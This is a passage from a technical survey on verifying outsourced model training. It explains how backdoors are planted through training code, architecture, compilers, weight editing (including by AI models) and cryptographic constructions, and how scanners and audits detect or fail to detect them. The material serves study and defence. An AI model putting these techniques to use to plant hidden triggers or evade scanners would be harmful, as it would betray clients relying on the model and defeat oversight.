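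On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network trained from scratch had 65.3% accuracy with or without the backdoor. When a nine-pixel trigger was added to the images, the backdoored network gave the attacker's chosen answer, "hen", 99% of the time. Another backdoor did not require the attacker to alter the input. A model that judged film reviews learned to rate reviews containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive, and did so 98% of the time, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. In a third experiment, a model that counted faces in photographs secretly identified four particular people when one pixel was switched off, with 62% accuracy.

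Computing the extra loss slows training. The attack code can reduce the slowdown by running only late in training or on a tenth of the batches. A client could look for the slowdown, but would need to know how long an honest run takes on the same hardware with the same settings.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also examined the automatic tests in three popular training libraries and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contains), not its value. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gao and colleagues from the same year on backdoors in the machine-learning framework or the programming environment.

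To expose altered code, the training record must identify the exact version of the training script and of every library used. Even then, the record shows only what the provider says it ran. A stronger test is for the verifier to repeat some of the training steps with its own clean copy of the agreed software. At any repeated step where the provider's code added a second loss, the clean copy will produce different weights. If the verifier uses the provider's software instead, it will reproduce the backdoor and the weights will match.

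### The architecture

The backdoors described so far are in the weights, so a client could remove them by retraining from random weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes one that survives retraining because it is in the architecture. It consists of an added connection that carries the original image directly to a late layer of the network, and a few fixed operations that detect a small checkerboard. The detector outputs roughly zero when the checkerboard is absent, so the network works normally, but when the checkerboard is present it outputs a number that far exceeds everything else in the layer.

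The detector contains no adjustable weights, so training cannot change it. The rest of the network could learn to cancel its effect only if the detector fired during training, and clean images rarely set it off. On CIFAR-10, the altered network scored 80.2% on ordinary images and 10.0%, no better than guessing, on images with the checkerboard. An unaltered network scored 81.4% and 77.8%. After the researchers reset all the weights and trained the altered network on photographs of celebrities, it classified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith. The attacker could not have chosen that answer, because this design disrupts the model's output without controlling what it becomes.

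Küchler and colleagues describe a more harmful version for language models. Servers usually save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The researchers altered the architecture of Gemma, an open model from Google, so that a user who began a prompt with a secret command could receive another user's answer or replace it. The altered model copies data between users' places in the batch, so the attack works every time the command activates it. They also wrote a program that analyses a model's operations and can prove that no user's input affects another's output. They ran it on public models from Hugging Face and found more than 200 with leaks of this kind. Those leaks were caused by dynamic quantization, a way of compressing numbers while a model runs, rather than by an attack.

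If the altered architecture is part of the agreed specification, replay offers no more protection than it does against poison in the agreed data. The client has to compare the architecture in the record with the one it asked for, or have an expert read it. Reading the architecture is more practical than reading the weights, since it may take up only a few pages of code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected connections between input and output, but warn that networks designed by automatic search are so irregular that a person could easily miss one. Automatic detectors are difficult to assess because, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for backdoors of this type.

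### The compiler

Before deploying a model, the client often runs it through a compiler, which translates it into fast code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) shows that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor during this step. The client could not detect such a backdoor by examining the original weights.

A backdoor can appear during compilation even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilers rearrange arithmetic to make it faster, which changes the rounding. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured differences of no more than about one part in a million in ordinary models, and none of them changed an answer. They then prepared models in which such a difference did change the answer. For example, a neuron might pass on only values above 3. The attacker designs a trigger that gives 2.9999999 in the original model and 3.0000001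 in the compiled one. The trigger therefore activates the neuron only after compilation, and the attacker trains the later layers to turn that faint signal into the wrong answer.

The researchers tested six image models with three widely used compilers on two types of chip. Before compilation, the trigger had no more effect than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models about the same as clean ones. After compilation, the attack succeeded between 96.6% and 100% of the time. On ordinary images, each compiled model agreed with its uncompiled version at least 99.9% of the time. The researchers could also target one combination of compiler and chip, with a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time there and no better than chance under the other five.

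They also looked at 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which nobody is known to have prepared in this way. For 31 of them, they constructed triggers that made compilation change the model's answer. They did this by searching for inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use. Still, it means that a test of the uncompiled model is not strictly a test of the compiled one.

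Replaying the training would expose a model prepared like this, because the attacker had to adjust the weights after the normal run, but not a malicious compiler, which runs after training has ended. To detect a malicious compiler, the record has to continue past the final checkpoint and include the compiler's version and a hash of the compiled file, so that a verifier can recompile the model and compare the hashes.

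### Editing the finished weights

The most direct method is to train the model honestly and then change some of its parameters. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this by hand to image classifiers. They first switched off neurons one at a time to find those the model could do without. From these they picked the ones whose activations differed most between images with and without the trigger, and increased the weights feeding them to widen the gap. They then shifted each neuron's threshold so that it stayed almost inactive on clean images, and strengthened its connection to the output they wanted.

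The edited models gave that answer on at least 96% of triggered images and lost no more than about 3 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Editing took a few minutes for small networks and an hour for the largest. It needed as few as 50 sample images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do as well.

It is less clear how well such edits survive further training. Hong and colleagues trained their edited models for five more passes over clean data, and the attack success rate fell by at most about 11 points. The silent neurons helped the backdoors survive, because a neuron that outputs zero on clean data gets no gradient to change its weights. But one pass of fine-tuning removed the hand-edited backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried. The results may differ because Bober-Irizar's team moved its model from German to Belgian traffic signs, while Hong's team kept to the same task.

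Editing a model's weights by hand took expertise in 2022, but AI models can now do it. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash, a cheap language model, a written description of a backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews. The backdoor had to make the target, one of three small open language models, label positive reviews negative whenever § came right after "Sentiment:". DeepSeek Flash could test its edits but could not train the target, and nobody told it which weights to change. It succeeded in all 18 attempts, with an average attack success rate of 99.2%. Each attempt took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average. One edit changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

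*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested five AI models under stricter conditions, in which they could not run the target model. All five backdoored a small digit classifier, and one edit changed only six weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also backdoored a larger image classifier and a small language model.

Both studies used classification, where the attacker needs to change only a single answer. Longer output is harder to control. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) reports that earlier weight edits often made a language model first agree to a harmful request and then refuse it. Attackers are making progress on this problem. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reprograms dormant neurons so that an AI agent carries out actions the attacker chooses.

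Hong and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a tool that finds every such edit, and compared the task to finding every possible backdoor in a compiled program. They proposed instead requiring the provider to attach a proof that it trained the model exactly as the client prescribed. The proof could be a zk-SNARK, a short cryptographic certificate that a computation was done correctly, but they added that nobody could yet produce one efficiently for neural network training.

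Checkpoints would expose an edit to the weights. If the provider changed the weights after the last training step, the hash of the delivered weights will not match that of the final checkpoint. If it made the change earlier and recorded the result as a checkpoint, honest training from the previous checkpoint will not reproduce that result. The verifier will discover this only if it repeats the stretch of training that contains the edit. The spot check in the earlier example, which repeats 20 of 1,000 stretches, would have only a 2% chance of finding an edit confined to one stretch.

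### Skipping work to save money

A provider with no interest in backdoors may still cheat to save money on computing. It could stop after 80,000 of the agreed 100,000 training steps and save a fifth of the cost. It could also train on only part of the data, or start from a cheaper base model. A simple accuracy test may not reveal this, since the last part of a long run often improves average accuracy only slightly.

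A subtler way to save money is to use lower precision. Computers can store each number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and shorter numbers need less memory and time but are less precise. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, the computer rounds the result back to 1. After a thousand such steps, the weight would still be 1 when it should be 2. Well-designed training software avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, but a provider could save memory, and therefore money, by leaving that copy out.

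Many honest training runs use 16-bit numbers for most of their calculations, so low precision is cheating only if the agreement rules it out. The record therefore has to include the number format for each part of the calculation, the number of steps, and the starting weights.

A verifier is much more likely to catch skipped steps than a single edit to the weights. If the provider skipped 200 of the 1,000 stretches and invented their checkpoints, the same spot check would miss all of them only about 1% of the time, assuming the verifier recognises an invented checkpoint when it tests one. Lower precision affects every stretch, so the verifier will always repeat some of the affected work, but it is hard to tell the effects of coarser rounding from the numerical drift that occurs in honest training.

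## Testing and scanning the delivered model

Replaying part of a training run requires a training record, which many clients never receive. They have only the finished model, or access to it on the provider's servers, so the obvious check is to test it.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose the bank runs its loan model on 10,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no wrong decisions. If the model's true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model is wrong on less than about 0.03% of applications. In general, after n tests without an error, the 95% bound is close to 3/n.

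This bound applies only to the mixture of applications from which the bank drew its sample. If a share q of them contains the trigger, then

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × failure rate without the trigger + q × failure rate with it.

Suppose one genuine application in a million is for an amount ending in 37, which is the trigger. A backdoor that works every time then adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 test applications contains the trigger. The fraudster can still use the backdoor every time by applying only for amounts ending in 37.

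Running more tests helps little. The bank would need about three million random applications for a 95% chance of including even one that ends in 37, and triggers for language models can be far rarer. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3 × 10²² possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Some prompts are more likely than random ones to reveal a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes tests on six backdoored open models. Repeating the same prompts failed to reveal the backdoor in five of them. When the researchers instead fed each answer back to the model as its next prompt, the backdoor appeared in four models within two steps and in a fifth within four steps. It did not appear in the sixth, Gemma-3, within ten steps. The backdoor also activated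 much less often in some models than in others, about once per 190 steps in Llama-3.2 compared with once per 14 in Qwen-3.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A client can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up. Neural Cleanse, the best-known tool for this, relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces how much an input must change to produce one particular answer. Getting a model to label any photograph a "ship" normally takes a large change to the picture, but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for "ship".

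Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, explain the procedure. The client needs the model and a few correctly labelled images. For each class, the tool searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that class as its answer, and adds up how much each pixel has changed. It then looks for a class whose total is out of line with the others:

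anomaly index = distance from the median total ÷ MAD.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance from the median, scaled to be comparable to a standard deviation. The tool flags a class if its index is above 2, which corresponds roughly to a 95% confidence interval. If the median total is 100 and the MAD is 20, the tool flags a class that needs a change of 30, which has an index of 3.5, but not a class that needs 65, which has an index of 1.75.

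The method assumes that the trigger is small. Some attacks evade it by slightly warping the whole image, which people rarely notice. Another tool, TABOR, assumes the trigger is a geometric shape or symbol in a corner of the image. Neuron Inspect maps which pixels matter most to each answer, and assumes the map for the backdoored class will look much the same from one image to the next.

Jia and colleagues showed that a provider can evade Neural Cleanse even with the kind of trigger it was designed to find. They trained backdoored models on CIFAR-10 with a lower learning rate for poisoned examples than for clean ones, using ten models for each ratio of the two rates. When the rate for poisoned examples was a hundredth of the rate for clean ones, Neural Cleanse missed five of the ten models.

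In the simple loan model, cutting the learning rate to a hundredth of its value makes the first poisoned row raise the weight b by 0.0098 instead of 0.98, so the provider can stop at whatever backdoor strength it wants. A weak backdoor's target class stands out less from the others, but the fraudster with ten applications could still use the backdoor. Jia and colleagues concluded that a client should compare several providers' work on the same part of the run instead of inspecting the final model.

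### Looking for outliers inside the network

Two other well-known methods examine activations, the numbers that each layer of a network produces as it processes an input. In the loan example, the model approves most of the applications labelled "approve" because of good finances, but it approves the poisoned ones because of the 37. The two groups may produce different activations even though the model gives the same answer. Activation clustering groups the training examples within each class by their activations and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along it.

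Both methods need the poisoned examples, so they suit a client who trains its own model on data collected from strangers. A dishonest provider will not hand over those examples. Jia and colleagues add that newer attacks train the model to give triggered and ordinary inputs similar activations.

A related approach checks each input while the model is in use. These detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that detectors based on unusual activations did well on language models with a simple trigger, but two of them were close to guessing when the trigger depended on context. The paper's own method was nearly perfect on the contextual trigger and scored about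 0.99 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors. Such a detector could protect a model in use, but it does little to help the client decide whether to accept the model, because nobody has sent a triggered input by then.

### Scanners for language models

Microsoft recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first defence against programs hidden in model files, such as those Düzgün found on Hugging Face. Malware scanning can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor contains no program.

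Trigger reconstruction is also much harder in language models. Neural Cleanse tries each possible answer in turn, which is easy when there are ten, but there are more than 10³¹ possible seven-token answers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five existing search methods to language models and found that their AUROC, measured over whole models instead of inputs, averaged only 0.61.

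Their own scanner searches for the attacker's chosen output rather than the trigger. A model trained many times on the same output tends to complete it once given the first word, even without the trigger. The scanner therefore appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to 20 ordinary prompts and records what the model writes next. After "Click", a clean model continues differently for each prompt, while a backdoored one may produce the same malicious link every time. The scanner needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so a client could use it on a hosted model if the provider shares those probabilities.

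*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that relies on backdoored models often memorising their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it generate text under 510 different settings. This text often contains poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments that recur most and tries them in front of ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner measures how much each of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

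The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. These almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and see where the activations differ most. One of their backdoors produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about six standard deviations, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series by nearly three. An auditor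 could therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a trigger in a suspect model's weights without running the model. The method subtracts the weights of the public base model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. It compares the results with the same calculation for several clean fine-tuned models, because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

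| Scanner | Models tested | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 153, mostly 7 to 8 billion parameters | Average AUROC of 0.98 | Expects one fixed output |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 backdoored and 13 clean, 270 million to 14 billion | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code; no false alarms | Needs memorised poisoned examples |
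| Haselhorst and colleagues | 8 backdoored, 7 to 9 billion | Signal in all 8 | Weak when the trigger is an arbitrary string |
| Khilar | 14 backdoored, under 0.5 billion | Named part of the trigger in all 14 | Untested on large models |

### How far to trust a scan

The results in the table are good, and a scan is worth running. But most of the backdoors in these studies came from fairly standard recipes, and each scanner's designers usually planted the backdoors themselves. Bullwinkel's team ran Shen's scanner on its own backdoored models and detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama-3.1 and 43% of those based on a small version of Qwen. These detection rates are not directly comparable with an AUROC, but they suggest that success depends heavily on which models a researcher tests.

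The largest independent evidence comes from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The organisers trained backdoored and clean models and kept the test models secret from competitors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports trigger-reconstruction results for 17 rounds covering images, text, games and network security. The best entry scored above 0.9 in 15 of them. Methods that looked only for unusual statistics in the weights were faster but worked best on small models. In the 2024 language-model round, two teams, including Shen's, scored a perfect 1.00.

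Yet the same report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. The perfect scores came under favourable conditions, because every trigger and output in that round was a fixed string of tokens and the organisers used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. A provider could choose a weaker backdoor or a trigger that depends on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers that depend on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did, but succeeded only with toy examples.

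Bullwinkel's scanner has a related limitation. It can search for triggers without knowing the backdoor, but its final step uses one scoring rule for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. Someone would have to write a new rule to recognise, say, a model that occasionally approves a bad loan. The search itself would probably fail on a backdoor made by editing the finished weights, because the model would have had no poisoned examples to memorise.

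False alarms matter too, particularly when someone scans a whole repository. With no false alarms on 13 clean models, the same calculation as for the bank's test gives a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the false-alarm rate. At that rate, the scanner would flag more than 1,800 of 9,000 clean models. An alarm also doesn't prove tampering, because Reese and colleagues found that honestly trained models can acquire "natural" triggers by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass.

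Scanning is worthwhile partly because an attacker who spends $50 on fine-tuning, as ProjectDiscovery did, may not take the trouble to hide the traces that ordinary poisoning leaves. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that any trigger a model can learn from poisoned data is simple enough for an inspector to reconstruct from the weights. The argument does not apply to an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors made this way are undetectable.

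How much an attacker loses by evading a scanner varies widely. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the clean model. In one series of tests, this moved the Harry Potter prompts from first to 31st among the 518 groups, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that evasion ruins the backdoor, but a 13% success rate would be enough for some attackers.

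Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep the scanner's measurement low. The scanner missed the trigger in all eight, and every backdoor still worked every time. Evasion probably didn't weaken the backdoors because the scanner measures one narrow effect in a few early layers, which training can suppress without disturbing the rest of the model. A provider can test a model against any published scanner before delivery, so a clean result is stronger evidence if the client uses a method the provider could not have anticipated.

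### Proving a test score

Ordinary accuracy tests have weaknesses unrelated to triggers. A provider that knows the test questions in advance can train the model to answer them. If the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, it can also run the test on a better model than the one the client is paying for.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent both. The auditor first decides what to measure and which scores are acceptable, and the provider commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts. The provider runs the committed model on them and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the auditor check that the score is correct without seeing the weights. Because the proof covers only running the finished model, the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took.

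Producing the proof for a text of 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters. The smaller models also needed a commitment that took 138 to 206 seconds to produce, but the provider can reuse it in later audits. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second.

The researchers timed each operation they implemented separately, using artificial data of the right dimensions, and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model may take longer than these estimates. A thorough test would also need many texts. If the time grew in proportion, 10,000 texts at 50 seconds each would take one GPU nearly six days.

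The proof also applies to a copy of the model whose weights the provider has rounded to integers. Chen and colleagues showed with their compiler attack that rounding can activate a backdoor, so the copy and the original may behave differently.

A client that receives the weights has little use for such a proof, since it can run the test itself. The method is more useful for hosted models, though the client would still need some assurance that later answers come from the committed weights.

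An auditor can test safety with texts such as harmful requests that the model should refuse. Fixing the weights first stops the provider from tailoring the model to those texts, but it does not rule out a backdoor. A backdoor leaves the score unchanged unless one of the texts contains its trigger, which the auditor is unlikely to include. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a general guarantee of safety.

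### Judging accuracy with fewer labels

Sometimes the main expense in testing a model is obtaining the correct answers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) gives the example of models that predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction may require a laboratory experiment. To estimate a model's error rate to within η, a client working alone needs roughly 1/η² correct answers, or about 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point.

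Interactive verification, which Goldwasser and others developed in 2021, transfers most of this work to an untrusted prover. The prover supplies the 10,000 answers without knowing which of them the client already has. If 1% of the prover's answers are false, a client that has 300 of the correct answers will catch at least one false one about 95% of the time. The number of answers the client needs to obtain itself therefore grows in proportion to 1/η instead of 1/η².

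Canetti and colleagues reduce the client's work further by using two competing provers, at least one of them honest. To choose the more accurate of two models, the client sends the same test inputs to both provers, who report the correct answers and each model's predictions. If the provers disagree on any value, the client checks one disputed value itself and then trusts the prover who was right about it, so a single laboratory experiment may be enough.

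This simple version can miss very small differences in accuracy. For a more precise comparison, the client tests only inputs on which the two models disagree, and the provers help it draw a fair random sample of those inputs. When all inputs are equally likely and every mistake counts the same, the client very probably chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, for any small ε it chooses. For other kinds of error and other distributions of inputs, the bound is 3 + ε times.

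These guarantees still concern average error. If two models both get 5% of inputs wrong and one also has a backdoor that affects one input in a million, their error rates differ by a factor of only 1.00002. Either model could satisfy the guarantee for a client who chose ε = 0.01.

The more precise version could in principle expose a backdoor if the client had an honestly trained model that was otherwise identical to the suspect one. The two would disagree only on triggered inputs, so every sampled input would contain the trigger. But to find those inputs, the honest prover would in effect have to find the trigger. Canetti and colleagues show that, without special knowledge of the models, the provers' work can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, this holds even if everyone can read the weights.

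## Backdoors that inspection of the delivered model cannot find

A provider can train a backdoored model to evade any published scanner, and someone can then build a better scanner. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if certain widely used cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors evade every scanner that runs in a reasonable time, including scanners nobody has invented yet.

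In their version of the loan example, the provider keeps a secret key to the bank's model. With the key, it can work out a few tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the amount, that will get any given application approved. The provider can then sell this as a "profile-cleaning" service. The changes can differ from one applicant to the next, so there may be no fixed trigger like the 37 for the bank to find.

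### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms:

- **Backdoor** replaces honest training. It takes the training data and returns a classifier and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes an input x and the key, and returns a similar input x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

In the bank example, Backdoor produces the loan model and Activate computes what an applicant should change. A fixed limit on the distance between x and x′ keeps the changes small.

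To define "undetectable", the researchers compare Backdoor with the honest training algorithm, which they call Train. Suppose a tester receives a model and has to decide which of the two algorithms produced it. The tester's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P(tester answers "backdoored" if Backdoor made the model) − P(tester answers "backdoored" if Train made it) |.

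Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect detection gives 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n that sets the level of security, much like the length of an encryption key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

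The definition has a weaker and a stronger version. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs to the model and see its answers, like the customer of a hosted model. Under white-box undetectability, the tester also sees the architecture and every weight.

Any efficient test a client might run counts as a tester, so backdoored models pass it almost as often as honest ones do. This includes tests of robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. Even if Train always produced perfectly robust models, no efficient test could distinguish them from backdoored models in which every input has a small change that flips the answer.

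The tester can also run Train on the same data, but comparing the resulting honest model with the delivered one doesn't help, because even two honest runs produce different weights if they use different random numbers. For a useful comparison, the tester would have to repeat the run with the same random numbers and be sure that they were generated honestly.

### A signature check inside the model

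The simpler of the two main constructions in the 2022 paper works on any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which people normally use to prove who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message.

The provider trains a classifier h honestly and then adds a signature check that runs alongside it. The new classifier treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and some positions σ that may hold a signature. Its output is

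- the answer specified by y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y;
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

Activate signs the application and writes the signature into σ. The applicant could hide the signature in the last digits of several amounts. A real signature takes hundreds of bits, so a photograph has more room for one than a short loan form.

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a cruder check. It splits the input into n groups of values, and a secret pattern specifies whether each group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. An input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching a random pattern, which for n = 100 is about 1 in 10³⁰. Anyone who knows the pattern can make an input match by changing the sign of at most one value per group. But an inspector who reads the weights learns the pattern and can then use the backdoor. With a signature check, the weights reveal only the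 public key, which can't be used to produce signatures.

Nobody without the secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the new classifier and h disagree, so querying the classifier will not expose the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", meaning that people who buy altered applications from the provider can't use them to work out how to alter another one.

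However, the signature check is still in the weights, and an inspector might recognise it. The researchers describe a four-layer version, which would add no depth to most networks. They think it might be hard to notice but could not prove this.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The construction for white-box testers leaves nothing extra in the model. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the model computes many features of the input and adds them up with different weights. Each feature has the form

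φ(x) = cos(2π(g · x + b)).

Here g is a list of random numbers, one for each input value, and g · x means multiplying each input value by its random number and adding the results. The offset b is also random. Training leaves g and b fixed and sets only the weight of each feature in the final sum. The sign of that sum is the model's answer.

An honest provider draws g from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A dishonest one first chooses a secret key k, which is a small change to a few of the input values. It then draws every g so that g · k is extremely close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input shifts the angle inside each cosine by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, and half a turn reverses the sign:

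φ(x + k) ≈ −φ(x).

All the features change sign together, so a final sum of −0.8 (a refusal) becomes about +0.8 (an approval). This works for any weights that training produces, provided the original sum was not too close to zero. The provider carries out the rest of the run honestly and can even show the client the random numbers it used.

A client who knew k could compute g · k for each feature and see the half-integers immediately. Without k, the client would have to search for one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the input has values. Along that direction the lists g fall into thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", but in other directions they look normal. Telling them from honestly generated random numbers is a form of a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution to it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for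 finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on nobody being able to find such vectors efficiently.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative sums. The random weights vary slightly more than they should in one secret direction. They assume that detecting such a direction is hard when it involves only a few inputs, a problem known as sparse PCA. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee is weaker here because the tester's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

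In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) used only standard Python libraries to plant the Fourier-feature backdoor in a model with 64 input values and 1,200 features. The model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor. The key changed the model's answer on 86.9% of inputs, and on more than 99% after the researchers required g · k to be closer to a half-integer. None of their six statistical tests found a difference from a model without the backdoor. But they did not claim that models this small are cryptographically secure, so a more determined search might find the key.

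Their results also suggest that the backdoor gave its owner little extra power. The real key was more reliable, but a fake key chosen at random still changed the answer on 48.9% of inputs. At that rate, a fraudster without the key who submitted five randomly altered applications would have about a 97% chance of changing at least one refusal, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Backdoors that even unlimited computing power would miss

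Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that outsiders can efficiently outperform the key in the 2022 Fourier-feature construction generally. They designed a backdoor whose owner can do something nobody else can. It works in networks with many layers, under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by a matrix A of random normal numbers to produce m values, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes A.
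- The later layers can learn freely, but they must not stretch some distances enormously more than others.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The dishonest provider starts with a secret list z of n values, each +1 or −1. It then draws the rows of A at random, subject to the condition that each row multiplied by z gives almost zero. The rest of the training is honest. For any input x,

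A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, and the model's outputs are nearly equal. The 2022 backdoors make similar inputs produce opposite answers, whereas this one makes distant inputs produce almost the same output.

The backdoor is hard to detect in the finished model because honest matrices also have lists z that make Az almost zero. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so if n is much larger than m, many of them will do this by chance. Finding one is hard, but the provider avoids the search by choosing z before A.

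Theorem 7 of the paper makes this precise. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) ÷ (√(nm) × β).

The distance is the greatest advantage that any tester can have in detecting the backdoor, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The strength is the smallest difference in output that an outsider can efficiently achieve with two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference the backdoor's owner ever gets, so a value above 1 means the owner has an advantage. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound on distance requires no unproven assumption, but the bound on strength assumes that lattice problems are hard.

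For a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, n is a million. If the first layer compresses the image to m = 10,000 values, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁵ ÷ β. But each layer can multiply β by 100 with the usual setting of leaky ReLU, a common activation function, so ten layers could reduce the guaranteed strength to about 100,000.

Bogdanov and colleagues also found a simple test that does about as well as the distance bound allows. It adds up the squares of all the numbers in A. The condition on z makes each row slightly shorter than it should be, which lowers the total by about m. In the example, an honest total would be around 10 billion with a standard deviation of about 141,000, and the backdoor would lower it by only 10,000, so the test would do little better than guessing.

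The researchers tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar items. A simple classifier using these embeddings identified the type of clothing about 89% of the time, whereas purely linear models reach at most 84%. The researchers then took a picture of an ankle boot, reduced its contrast to make room for the change, and added an enlarged version of z. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's embedding was.

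This experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees very little at n = 784 and m = 256, where the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength well below 1. The researchers did not estimate the true distance.

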